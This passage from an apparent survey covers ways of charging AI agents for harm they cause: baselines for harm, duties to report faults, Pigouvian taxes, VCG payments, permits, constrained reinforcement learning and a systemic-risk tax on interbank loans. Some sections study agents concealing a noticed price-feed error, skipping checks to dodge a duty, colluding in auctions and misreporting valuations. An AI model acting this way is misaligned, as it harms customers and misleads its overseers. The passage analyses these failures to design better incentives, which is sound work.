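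This formula rewards helping as well as penalising harm. A variant replaces V(final situation) with the smaller of V(final situation) and V(starting situation), so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. In one example, agents take turns playing with a doll. The first agent moves the doll closer to most of the others under the main formula, but leaves it where it was under the variant, because moving it would make one of them worse off.

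In the main experiment, two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. When both worked at the same time, using a version of the formula that counts the second agent's rewards as they arrive, the results depended on α₂ as follows (with α₁ = 1):

| α₂ | What the first agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
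| 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the second 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, the first agent gives up 8 to save the second 8, which doesn't improve the total. The designer could set the weight almost anywhere and get the same total, but only because the harm was so much larger than the first agent's loss from preventing it.

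The second agent followed a fixed plan in this experiment, but in most systems the other agents would be learning too. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer no method for identifying other agents' goals, or for comparing agents' rewards when they are on different scales.

### Saying nothing about a fault

Suppose several firms' trading agents use the same price feed, and a software update introduces an error into it. One agent notices the error. Reporting it would take time worth 1 to the agent, and customers would lose 10 before somebody repaired the feed. If the agent said nothing, customers would lose 60.

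| Baseline | Customers' loss in the baseline | Charge for silence | Charge for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state (the feed works) | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Inaction, from the start or stepwise | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Duty to report | 10 | 50 | 0 |

Under either inaction baseline, the agent loses no reward by staying silent and loses 1 by reporting, so training favours silence. If the penalty also applied to improvements, as in attainable utility preservation, the agent would be penalised 50 for reporting, because its report would change the customers' loss by 50. With a duty baseline and λ = 1, the agent loses 50 by staying silent and only 1 by reporting.

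Using the starting state as the baseline also gives the agent a reason to report the error, but the agent then incurs a penalty of 10 for damage it could not have prevented. An agent that had never seen the error would incur the full penalty of 60.

If agents only have to report the errors they notice, an agent can avoid this duty by not looking for errors. The duty therefore also has to require reasonable checks, which teams of language-model agents often neglect.

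### Counterfactual and causal definitions of harm

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it means to harm someone, and two groups of researchers have tried to settle enough of the question for use in AI. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a default action:

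harm = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max( 0, U(y*) − U(actual outcome) )

U is how well off the person is, y* is each outcome that the default action might have led to, and P is the probability of y* given what actually happened.

A hypothetical disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under either treatment, 80 per cent survive. But treatment 1 kills nobody, whereas half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived without it. If a death counts as a loss of 1, the expected harm per patient is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

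Richens and colleagues then subtract λ × harm from U. Their λ differs from the penalty weight in earlier sections, because U already includes the patient's losses. At λ = 0, losses and gains count equally, and a higher λ makes a loss count for more than an equal gain. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, doses slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

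They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward based only on outcomes can lead the agent to do needless harm after some change in the environment, even if the agent is retrained. To calculate a charge, the designer therefore needs both recorded losses and a causal model of what would have happened otherwise. Such a model is hard to build for a market or a power grid.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Under this definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and if a different action could have led to a better one. Failing to tip a waiter counts as harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects a tip.

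In their main example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. The system is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but the car will crash in 8. It steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the crash would have. Suppose his wellbeing is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car. The manufacturer compares the fence with doing nothing, and concludes that the car left Bob 0.5 better off. Bob says that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him, so it left him 0.5 worse off. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that they disagree about whether alerting Bob was a real option.

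The two definitions also differ when an agent follows the rules and does harm anyway. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended drug, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero because the doctor followed them. Beckers and colleagues consider this plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no treatment.

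A charge based only on duty has the same gap, because an agent could do any amount of harm that its duties allow. A designer could close the gap by using whichever baseline, duty or inaction, leads to the smaller loss. However, the agent would then be penalised for bad luck without being rewarded for good luck, which could discourage it from giving treatments that help most patients.

Like leave-one-out charges, comparisons with inaction fail when someone else would have done the same harm anyway. If Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have robbed him, both groups can still find that Alice harmed Bob, by holding fixed the fact that Eve did not rob him. Richens and colleagues warn against always doing this. If Alice shoots a prisoner to spare him from being tortured to death, holding fixed the fact that the torturer did not kill him would leave out her reason for shooting him.

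### Who had a duty to help

Neither definition determines what duties people or agents have to each other. Richens and colleagues let the person applying the formula choose the default action. In their examples, a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms the patient, but a bystander who fails to give it does not. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. An AI agent's duties could come from laws, contracts, professional standards or an operator's instructions.

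Measuring harm against a default outcome can make too many people responsible. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and that Eve then robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default outcome must be that nobody robs Bob. But Alice could have prevented the robbery by giving him the clubs, so she harmed him too under the definition by Beckers and colleagues. Measuring harm against default actions avoids this problem because each person has their own default. Eve's is to leave Bob alone and Alice's is to keep her clubs, so only Eve did harm.

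RECON, Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method from the previous section, has a similar weakness, because it can charge an idle robot for harm it took no part in.

Suppose that 100 agents notice the faulty price feed and none reports it. One report would have saved customers 50.

| Rule | Charge per silent agent | Total charge | Would an agent gain by reporting, at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent pays the full avoidable loss | 50 | 5,000 | Yes |
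| All agents share the avoidable loss | 0.50 | 50 | No |
| One named agent has the duty | 50 for that agent, 0 for the rest | 50 | Yes, if it is the named agent |

Dividing the loss among the agents fails because each share is smaller than the cost of reporting. Charging each agent the full loss can work, since an agent that fails to report pays only if nobody else reports. If the agents cannot see one another's reports, then in equilibrium each reports about 4 per cent of the time, which gives about four reports on average and a 2 per cent chance of none. If there are none, the total charge is 100 times the avoidable loss, which would be hard to justify if operators had to pay it in real money.

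If the designer names one agent to report the error, only one report is needed and no other agent is charged. The named agent might break down or miss the error, so the designer could name a second agent to report it if no report appears within a set time.

A duty must also be something the agent could have done. Beckers and colleagues point out that a surgeon does no harm by temporarily relieving a patient's incurable disease, even though the patient is still not healthy afterwards. An agent that had no access to the price feed, or no way to contact anyone about it, should receive no penalty.

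Duties can also produce too many reports. Suppose each report reduces the agent's reward by 1 and takes up 5 of other people's time, and the agent is unsure whether an error is real. If the agent is charged 50 for staying silent about a real error, it gains by reporting whenever the probability of an error is above 2 per cent. But with a total loss of 6 per report, reporting is worthwhile only when that probability is above 12 per cent. Charging the agent 5 for each report would correct this, because the time that others spend on false alarms is an externality too.

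## Setting the charge: taxes, permits and hard limits

Once a designer has attributed harm to agents, the designer can charge them for each unit of harm or issue a fixed number of permits to cause it. The designer can also set a limit on harm and use training to find the charge that keeps the agents within that limit.

### The Pigouvian rate

Suppose an agent chooses an amount q of some activity. The agent gains G(q) and others lose H(q). The best amount for everyone together, q*, is where one more unit adds as much harm as gain:

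G′(q*) = H′(q*)

G′ and H′ are the gain and the harm from one more unit. An agent that pays t per unit expands the activity until G′(q) = t, so it stops at q* if

t = H′(q*)

The correct rate is therefore the marginal harm at the best amount, which may be far from the current amount. A designer who can subtract all of H(q) from the reward, as in the penalty formula with λ = 1, does not have to work out q* because training searches for it.

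Ng and colleagues give an example with two oil refineries. Each can produce up to 100 million litres of fuel a day at a profit of $0.20 a litre, and each ton of greenhouse gas does $190 of harm. Emissions rise steeply at high output, and refinery 2 emits twice as much as refinery 1 for the same output.

| Per day | No charge | $190 per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery 1's output (million litres) | 100 | 62.7 |
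| Refinery 2's output (million litres) | 100 | 50.7 |
| Total emissions (tons) | 302,664 | 28,040 |
| Profit before the charge, minus harm | −$17.5 million | $17.4 million |

The charge cuts emissions by 91 per cent and output by 43 per cent. Ng and colleagues report emissions of 28,682 tons with the charge, but their own formula gives about 28,040.

At full production, refinery 1 causes an average of $0.19 of harm per litre, but its last litre causes $0.72. If a regulator charged $0.19 for every litre, the refinery would still make $0.01 on each and would keep producing at full capacity. Charging per ton avoids this mistake because every ton causes the same harm.

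The rate should leave out any harm that the agent already bears. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm that automates a job reduces workers' spending on the products of all N firms, including its own. If ℓ is the total loss of spending per automated task, the correct tax is

tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

In one illustration, with the wage set to 100, automating a task saves a firm 70 and reduces total spending by 35. With seven firms, each bears 5 of that loss itself, so the tax is 30 per task. The tax lowers the share of tasks each firm automates from 65 per cent to 35 per cent, which maximises their combined profit. If one company ran three of the seven firms, it would already bear 15 of the loss, so its tax should be 20.

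A tax on profits would not change what firms do in this model, because the choice with the highest profit before the tax also has the highest profit after it. For the same reason, multiplying an agent's whole reward by 0.8 does not change its best action. The charge has to depend on the harmful action itself. It may also have to rise as AI improves. If automated tasks produced more output, each firm would gain customers from its rivals by automating, and a tax of 30 would no longer be enough.

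### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

A Pigouvian tax requires the designer to know how much the harm matters to the people who suffer it. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, they report this themselves. Each participant i reports a value vᵢ(a) for every possible outcome a. An operator picks the outcome a* with the highest total and charges each participant its Clarke payment:

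payment of i = max over b of Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(b) − Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a*)

Participant i pays the highest total value the others could have had without i, minus the total value they actually get. In an auction for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, because that is what the item was worth to the bidder who would otherwise have won it.

Participants have no reason to lie. Subtracting the payment from participant i's own value gives

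net value of i = Σ_{all j} vⱼ(a*) − max over b of Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(b)

Participant i cannot affect the term after the minus sign, so it does best when the total for everyone is as high as possible. The operator is already looking for the outcome with the highest total, and an honest report helps the operator find it.

In the earlier example, three agents each gain 50 by acting, and outsiders lose 120 if two or more act. The operator lets one agent act and charges it a Clarke payment of 50, because another agent could have gained 50 in its place. If the agents' gains were 50, 40 and 30, the first would act and pay 40. A leave-one-out charge gave three active agents no reason to stop, because it held the others' actions fixed. Under the Clarke rule, the operator decides who acts, and the payment compares the chosen outcome with the best one available to the others.

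The outsiders also have to pay, because their presence reduces what the agents gain. Without them, all three agents would act and gain 150, but with them the agents gain only 50. The outsiders therefore owe 100 for being spared a loss of 120. Ng and colleagues describe the same problem in a sale, where an owner who keeps her property has to pay the buyer's full valuation of it. A designer could exempt the victims from paying, but they could then exaggerate their losses without paying for it.

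### Applying the mechanism to learning agents

Ng and colleagues apply the mechanism at every step of an environment with several reinforcement learning agents. Each agent reports a value for every possible joint action, equal to the reward it expects from then on minus the payments it expects to make later. The operator picks the joint action with the highest total value, and each agent's net reward is its reward minus its Clarke payment. This net reward matches the penalty formula with λ = 1 and the Clarke payment as the attributed harm, except that the agents no longer choose their own actions.

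Payments can cover effects on later steps. In one example, a factory makes one perishable item per step and has material for only two. Three agents value an item at 100, 80 and 60, and the third agent arrives at the second step. The first two get the items and each pays 60. The agent that takes the first item pays this before the third agent arrives, because the agent still waiting will have to outbid the newcomer.

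Ng and colleagues prove that an agent does best by reporting honestly if all the others do. The proof assumes that the agents treat one another in the same way and know how their environment works, which real agents would have to learn. Suppose two agents want a treasure at the end of a tunnel wide enough for only one of them. The treasure is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first gets the treasure and pays 90. But if the first agent predicts that payment and subtracts it from its value, it reports 10. The second agent then gets the treasure for 10, although the first values it more.

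They also apply the mechanism to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI system makes paperclips until it has used up everything people need. As the paperclips pile up, each new one should bring the system less reward, while other agents gain more from stopping production. Eventually the other agents' combined gain from stopping exceeds the system's gain from continuing, and the operator stops production.

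This argument relies on the system's reward per paperclip falling as it makes more, and on no single agent's reports outweighing everyone else's. If the system gets a constant 1,000 per paperclip and other agents measure serious harm in tens, the operator would let it continue. Ng and colleagues accept that social controls would not stop a single dominant agent. They also see no fundamental way to enforce the mechanism on powerful agents outside platforms built for it.

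### Collusion, operators and missing valuations

Collusion can remove the charge. Suppose agents A and B would each gain 10 from a project that costs C 50. If everyone is honest, the operator rejects the project. If A alone claims a gain of 60, the project goes ahead, but A pays 40 and ends up 30 worse off. If A and B both claim 60, the project goes ahead and neither pays anything, because it would have gone ahead on either claim alone. A and B then gain 10 each, and C loses 50. A company could do the same with two copies of one agent unless the operator knew that both belonged to it. Ng and colleagues describe a variant designed to resist collusion, the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism.

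The participants also have to trust the operator. In a second-price auction, a dishonest operator who sees a bid of 100 could invent a rival bid of 99 and collect almost all of the winner's gain. The reports may also contain private information, so one version of the mechanism adds randomness to the choice of outcome to let outsiders learn little about any one report.

If the people who suffer the harm are not represented, their losses count as zero. In the three-agent example, the operator would then let all three agents act and charge none of them. People may also not know how much they stand to lose, and Ng and colleagues cite research showing that honest reporting is harder to secure when participants are still learning their own valuations. The best joint action is also hard to compute, because twenty agents with ten possible actions each have 10²⁰ joint actions. In most large systems,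 the operator could only approximate the best one.

### Permits

A regulator can fix the total amount of harm and let the parties trade the right to cause it, instead of setting a price. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, traces this idea to Dales (1968). In 1972, Montgomery proved that if everything is known with certainty, then for every tax there is a number of permits that produces the same result.

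A single permit solves the three-agent example. Only the agent that holds it may act, so the total is 50, even if all three were acting before. A uniform charge per action cannot achieve this, because all three agents gain by acting if the charge is below 50 and none does if it is above 50. Weitzman (1974) likewise points out in *Prices vs. Quantities* that a price cannot control output when producers' costs are flat. If the agents' gains differ, trading moves the permit to the agent that gains most. A designer who controls the agents' software can enforce the limit by blocking the action for any agent without a permit.

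Ng and colleagues also use their refinery example to test permits with learning agents. They cap emissions at 15,000 tons a day and auction the permits in five batches of 3,000, with the winner paying the loser's bid. In one case, each refinery bids the full amount that a batch would add to its profit. In the others, two Q-learning agents learn how to bid.

| How the refineries bid | Average price per permit |
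|---|---|
| Each bids its full value for every batch | About $750 |
| Each learns to maximise its own profit | About $100 |
| Both learn to maximise their joint profit | $0 |
| Each learns to raise its own profit and lower its rival's | About $550 |

Ng and colleagues describe the zero price as collusion that the agents learned without communicating. But those agents were rewarded for their joint profit, so the result is not very surprising. The $100 price is more worrying because each of those agents was rewarded only for its own profit, yet they still paid far less than when they bid their full values.

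The cap held in every case, so low bids cost the regulator revenue but did not add to pollution. By contrast, collusion increased the harm under the VCG mechanism in the example of A, B and C. But nobody had shown that 15,000 tons was the right cap. If each ton does $190 of harm, a cap that tight leaves society about $0.7 million a day worse off than the tax.

Tradable permits work best when it does not matter who uses them. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can do better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. For example, a trading agent in a large market might sell its permit to an agent in a small market, where an asset sale of the same size would do more damage.

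A permit system also needs a rule for who gets the permits. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose permits for the computation that AI companies use, partly to reduce emissions. They review two common ways of giving permits away. Under grandfathering, each company receives permits for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. Under benchmarking, its allowance depends on its output and on a standard for how cleanly it should produce. If grandfathering were applied to AI agents, those that did the most harm before the system began would get the most permits, and agents that expected the system could do extra harm beforehand to get more.

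Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit as a way to charge for rare accidents. An AI company would pay in advance and get the money back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The charge would be in place before any harm occurred, but the deposit limits how much the company can lose.

### Prices or limits

A tax and a cap give different results when the regulator does not know what it would cost the agents to cut back. A tax fixes the price they pay and leaves the amount of harm uncertain. A cap fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman's 1974 paper compares the two, using curves that are close to quadratic near the best amount. Written in terms of harm, his result is

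advantage of a charge over a limit = σ² × (c − h) / (2c²)

Here c is how steeply the agents' cost of giving up another unit of the activity rises, and h is how steeply the harm from another unit rises. The size of the regulator's typical error about the agents' marginal cost is σ. A charge is better when c is larger than h, and a limit is better when h is larger. With σ = 10:

| c | h | Advantage of a charge |
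|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 10 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −100 |

With h = 10, the harm grows so quickly that any excess does a lot of damage. With c = 0.5, a small error in the charge greatly changes the agents' behaviour. Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it affects charges and limits equally, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs.

The automation tax shows that when harm rises smoothly, a charge can be set well away from its best level and still remove most of the loss. The best tax is 30, but a tax of 15 would still halve the excess automation. That would remove three quarters of the loss, because the loss grows with the square of the excess. A tax of 45 would do equally well, and the tax would be as bad as having none only if it reached 60.

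Near a collapse threshold, small errors in the charge matter much more. In the earlier market example, trading seizes up at the sixtieth sale, at a cost of 3,000. Suppose the 100 agents gain different amounts from selling, from 0.20 to 20 in steps of 0.20. With a charge of 8.30 per sale, 59 of them sell. At 8.10, one more agent sells, gaining 8.20 and costing everyone else 3,000. Setting the charge too high does much less harm, since a charge of 9.10 prevents four harmless sales worth about 35 in total.

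Issuing 59 permits would avoid both errors. If the regulator is unsure where the threshold is, it could issue 50 permits and give up gains of about 83. Weitzman's own example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would find the cheapest aircraft, but might not attract enough of them. He concludes that limits are often the safer choice when a planner knows little about the curves.

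Weitzman also found that charges become better relative to quantity limits as the number of independent producers grows. Errors about their costs partly cancel out, and the producers that can cut back at the lowest cost do more of it. But if all the producers use the same technology, their costs move together and they behave like a single producer. Many AI agents share a foundation model, so a regulator cannot assume that the errors will cancel out just because there are many agents.

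Economists who extended Weitzman's model to climate change tend to favour taxes over permits. One year's emissions are a tiny part of all the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, so the harm from another ton hardly changes within the year. The same reasoning would favour a charge for AI harms that build up slowly. A regulator can also combine a charge with a limit, and Weitzman notes in a later paper that the best combination is at least as good as either alone.

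### When only the average harm is known

These comparisons assume that every unit of the activity does the same harm, whoever carries it out. Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator who knows the average harm per unit but not which participants cause the most harm. A regulator of AI agents would be in this position if attribution had failed.

A uniform tax equal to the average harm can be worse than no tax when the more harmful agents also gain more from acting. Suppose one agent gains 10 from an action and does no harm, while another gains 30 and does harm of 40. Without a tax, total gains minus total harm equal 0. A tax of 20, the average harm, deters the harmless agent but leaves the other with a profit of 10, so the total falls to −10. A ban would give 0. If the agent that gains 30 were the harmless one, the same tax would stop only the harmful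 action, and the total would be 30.

Kang proves that a ceiling on how much each participant may do gives the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know whether the participants keenest on the activity tend to do more or less harm per unit. This holds even if the regulator can use any schedule of prices. If the regulator knows that the keenest participants tend to do the least harm per unit, a uniform tax is best.

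Hard limits may also suit harms that people think no one should be able to pay to cause. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that discrimination and loss of privacy may be poor candidates for a tax. An operator could pay the charge and continue to discriminate, so a designer might block such actions outright.

### Letting training find the penalty weight

Weitzman observed that the choice between prices and limits would not matter if planners could keep adjusting them and producers responded at once. Governments can't do this, but a designer training agents in a simulation can come close. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit d on expected harm, and the training algorithm adjusts λ until the agent meets it. After each batch of experience, the algorithm calculates

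new λ = max( 0, λ + η × (average harm − d) )

where η is a small step size. The agent then trains on its reward minus λ × harm. If harm is above the limit, λ rises, and if harm is below it, λ falls.

Suppose an agent's reward from trading an amount q is 10q − q²/2, and each unit traded does one unit of harm. For a given λ, the agent's best amount is 10 − λ. The designer sets a limit of 4, with λ starting at 0 and η = 0.5. The agent trades 10, so λ rises to 3. It then trades 7, and λ rises to 4.5. The steps get smaller until λ settles at 6 and the agent trades 4.

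This λ is the lowest weight that meets the limit, and it may differ from the true cost of a unit of harm. If a unit of harm costs others 2, the best amount of trading is 8, so the limit of 4 is too strict. With constrained training, the designer has to decide how much harm to allow instead of estimating what a unit of harm costs.

According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method converges to the best policy that stays within the limit, given unlimited data. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the method to limit underwater vehicles' power consumption. The algorithm finds a separate λ for each vehicle and task, so the designer doesn't have to test many weights by hand.

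The method also works for language models. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), λ rose while the model's answers were more harmful than the limit allowed and fell once they were within it. A looser limit made the answers more helpful but also more harmful, so the researchers still had to choose the limit that they thought balanced the two well.

If the agent cannot meet the limit, λ keeps rising. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to save energy in a building while keeping the temperature comfortable. Some runs began outside the comfortable range, so no agent could avoid discomfort entirely. In all ten training runs, λ rose to its ceiling of 100, while the highest fixed weight tested was 2. The agents reduced discomfort but used more energy than agents trained with that fixed weight. A limit of zero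 on harm would cause the same problem if agents could not control some of the causes of harm.

With several agents, each can have its own λ. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every agent adjusts its λ to its own record, and the group uses the average λ to choose actions. But a limit on average harm can hide dangerous behaviour. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that average harm meets the limit in the long run as long as λ does not keep growing at a steady rate, but the proof does not limit how many individual runs exceed it. The paper also gives an example in which the agent's learned model of harm misses an unsafe action, λ grows forever, and the agent never changes its behaviour.

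The three-agent example shows why an average can mislead. Suppose the designer limits the average number of active agents to one. If all three act together a third of the time and none acts the rest of the time, they meet the limit exactly. They gain 50 on average, but outsiders lose 40, so the average total is 10. With a single permit, the average total would be 50. A designer could limit expected shortfall instead of average harm, or limit the number of agents that act at once.

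### Learned prices and taxes in product markets

Another approach is to train a separate agent to set prices. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis et al., 2021) studies producers that draw on a shared resource, such as a fishery. Each producer's harvest leaves less for everyone later, and ordinary market prices do not reflect this. A "policymaker" agent learns to set prices while the other agents learn to respond. The designer can choose how much weight the policymaker gives to sustaining the resource, fairness, and the welfare of buyers and sellers.

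When the resource was scarce, the policymaker sustained it much better than the market equilibrium did. This approach avoids calculating the marginal harm directly, but the designer's weights determine what counts as a good price. Other researchers have trained agents to set taxes in social dilemmas.

*Pigouvian algorithmic platform design* (Norman, 2023, *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*) derives Pigouvian taxes to counter collusion between learning algorithms that set prices. The taxes lead the algorithms to the best outcome for society, even if the regulator does not know that outcome in advance. In a simulation, the algorithms learned to collude without the taxes and set competitive prices with them. The simulated market was very simple, so it provides little evidence about real markets with many products and changing demand.

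An online marketplace can also discourage collusion without a tax by changing which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, found that simple rules of this kind can in theory help consumers a great deal, even when sellers are very patient and want to collude. In their simulations, however, the marketplace sometimes had to favour some sellers over others based on their past behaviour. This made it harder for the algorithms to take turns serving customers and split the profits, and prices fell.

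## A full example: taxing the systemic risk of interbank loans

Banks lend to one another every day, and a bank that defaults can bring down its lenders, and then its lenders' lenders. The interest on a loan covers the lender's own risk, but neither bank pays for the risk to everyone else. *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks* (Poledna and Thurner, 2014) proposes taxing each loan in proportion to the loss it is expected to add to the whole system. The proposal measures a joint harm, attributes part of it to one loan and charges for that part before the banks agree to the loan.

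### DebtRank

The calculation starts from a table of which banks owe money to which. Let Lᵢⱼ be the amount that bank i owes bank j, and eⱼ bank j's equity. If bank i defaults, bank j loses this share of its equity:

Wᵢⱼ = min( 1, Lᵢⱼ / eⱼ )

(Poledna and Thurner print the borrower's equity in this formula, but their explanation calls for the lender's. The version here comes from Diem, Pichler and Thurner (2019), in *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?*)

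DebtRank, a measure inspired by Google's PageRank, then follows the losses through the network. If a bank loses half of its equity, its own creditors write down their loans to it by half, even though it has not defaulted. Bank i's DebtRank is the sum over all other banks of

Rᵢ = Σ hⱼ × vⱼ

where hⱼ is the share of its equity that bank j ends up losing, and vⱼ is bank j's share of all lending between banks. A DebtRank of 0.2 means that the default of bank i would affect a fifth of the value in the network. In the first application, to commercial banks in the United States, some fairly small banks turned out to be among the most important. According to the review *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017), this led to the idea that a bank can be "too central to fail".

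Each bank passes on losses only once, so that losses do not circulate forever. Diem and colleagues note that this can make the result too low, because a bank that suffers a second loss does not pass it on.

### Expected systemic loss and the tax

Let V be the total amount of lending between banks and pᵢ the probability that bank i defaults. Then

expected systemic loss = V × Σ ( pᵢ × Rᵢ )

tax on a loan = λ × max( 0, expected systemic loss with the loan − expected systemic loss without it )

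Poledna and Thurner write ζ for the penalty weight λ. At λ = 1, the borrower pays for the whole increase.

Suppose bank B owes bank C 60, and C has equity of 60. Bank A wants to borrow 10, either from B or from bank D, which owes nothing to anyone. B and D each have equity of 20, and every bank has a 1 per cent chance of default.

| | A borrows from B | A borrows from D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lender's equity lost if A defaults | 50% | 50% |
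| Share of C's equity lost if A defaults | 50% | 0% |
| Lending affected | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Increase in expected systemic loss | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Tax at λ = 1, as a share of the loan | 3.5% | 0.5% |

A is equally likely to repay either lender, so the lenders have no reason to treat the loan differently. But a loan from B adds seven times as much to the expected systemic loss as a loan from D, because B's troubles would spread to C. If B charges 2.00 per cent interest and D charges 2.05 per cent, A's choice depends on the tax as follows.

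| | Total cost from B | Total cost from D | A borrows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 2.00% | 2.05% | B |
| Flat tax of 0.2% | 2.20% | 2.25% | B |
| Systemic risk tax, λ = 0.02 | 2.07% | 2.06% | D |
| Systemic risk tax, λ = 1 | 5.50% | 2.55% | D |

The flat tax makes both loans more expensive without changing which is cheaper. The systemic risk tax changes A's choice even at λ = 0.02, because the two interest rates are so close.

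The tax on a loan also depends on which loans came first. If A had borrowed from B before B borrowed from C, A's loan would have added only 0.05 and B's would have added 0.90 instead of 0.60. The total is 0.95 in either order. This tax uses the actual order of the loans, while a Shapley value would average over the possible orders.

Some loans reduce the expected loss. If B lent 10 to C, B's net debt to C would fall from 60 to 50, and the expected loss from 0.60 to 0.42. Such a loan is not taxed, but the bank is not paid for it either, so banks cannot earn money by looking for risks to reduce.

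### Loans of equal size, unequal harm

Poledna and Thurner applied the formula to anonymised data on about 800 Austrian banks from 2006 to 2008. One interbank debt could add up to a thousand times as much to the expected systemic loss as another of the same size. The data included no credit ratings, so they gave every bank the same default probability, 0.25 per cent. The differences therefore came from the banks' positions in the network and their equity. A tax based only on loan size would charge the same amount on both debts.

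Diem and colleagues estimated how much risk banks could avoid by choosing different lenders. They rearranged the loans among the 70 largest Austrian banks, keeping each bank's total lending and total borrowing the same. The average DebtRank fell by a factor of about 3.5. A planner could achieve this reduction in theory, but the result does not show that banks would choose those loans themselves.

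Leduc and Thurner (2016), in *Incentivizing Resilience in Financial Networks*, studied what banks would choose in a simplified market where each loan is for one unit. Without a tax, many patterns of lending are stable, because lenders are indifferent between borrowers once the interest covers their risk. Leduc and Thurner proved that a systemic risk tax can leave only one pattern stable, the one with the lowest systemic risk for its volume of lending. A flat tax leaves several patterns stable and reduces lending. Their systemic risk tax exempts loans in the best pattern, so the regulator has to work out that pattern first.

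Their measure of harm also differs from DebtRank because it counts only banks that fail. In the small example, A's default would not bankrupt B, so both of A's possible loans would be tax-free.

### The simulation

To see how banks might respond to the tax, Poledna and Thurner simulated an economy with 20 banks, 100 firms and 1,300 households. Firms borrow from banks to pay wages, and banks that are short of cash borrow from other banks. If a firm goes bankrupt, its bank may default and start a cascade of bank failures. Before borrowing, a bank asks the central bank for the tax on a loan from each possible lender, then picks the offer with the lowest total cost. The tax revenue goes into a bailout fund.

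They ran the simulation 10,000 times in each setting:

| Setting | Largest cascades | Volume of lending between banks |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | Up to 20 banks | (The comparison) |
| Systemic risk tax, λ = 0.02 | Less than half as large | About the same |
| Flat tax of 0.2% per loan | About the same | Much lower |

The systemic risk tax eliminated the largest losses. The flat tax reduced losses slightly, but only because banks lent less. Flat rates of 0.1 and 0.5 per cent gave the same pattern.

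A weight of 0.02, far below the Pigouvian rate of λ = 1, worked in the simulation partly because lenders were nearly interchangeable. Under the model's formula, the interest rates available to any one borrower differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a very small tax can change which lender it chooses. Real banks may have stronger reasons to prefer a particular lender, in which case the tax might have to be higher.

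At λ = 1, average losses were half as large as at λ = 0.02, but lending also fell by about half. By Pigou's argument, the higher rate would be better if the extra safety were worth more than the lost loans. Poledna and Thurner prefer a rate that keeps the volume of lending unchanged, and they do not estimate the value of the lost loans.

The volume of new loans also does not show the change in what banks owed one another. Average net debts were 34 per cent lower with the systemic risk tax at λ = 0.02 than without a tax, and 16 per cent lower with the flat tax. This suggests that more of the loans offset one another. Fewer banks did the lending, which could create a different risk. Caccioli distinguishes losses, which pass from borrowers to lenders, from shortages of cash, which pass from lenders to borrowers. DebtRank measures only the losses, so the tax would not discourage banks from all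 depending on the same few lenders.

*DebtRank-transparency* (2013), by the same two researchers, simulated an earlier version of the idea that used a rule instead of a tax. Borrowers in the simulated market had to approach the lenders with the lowest DebtRank first.

### Testing the assumptions

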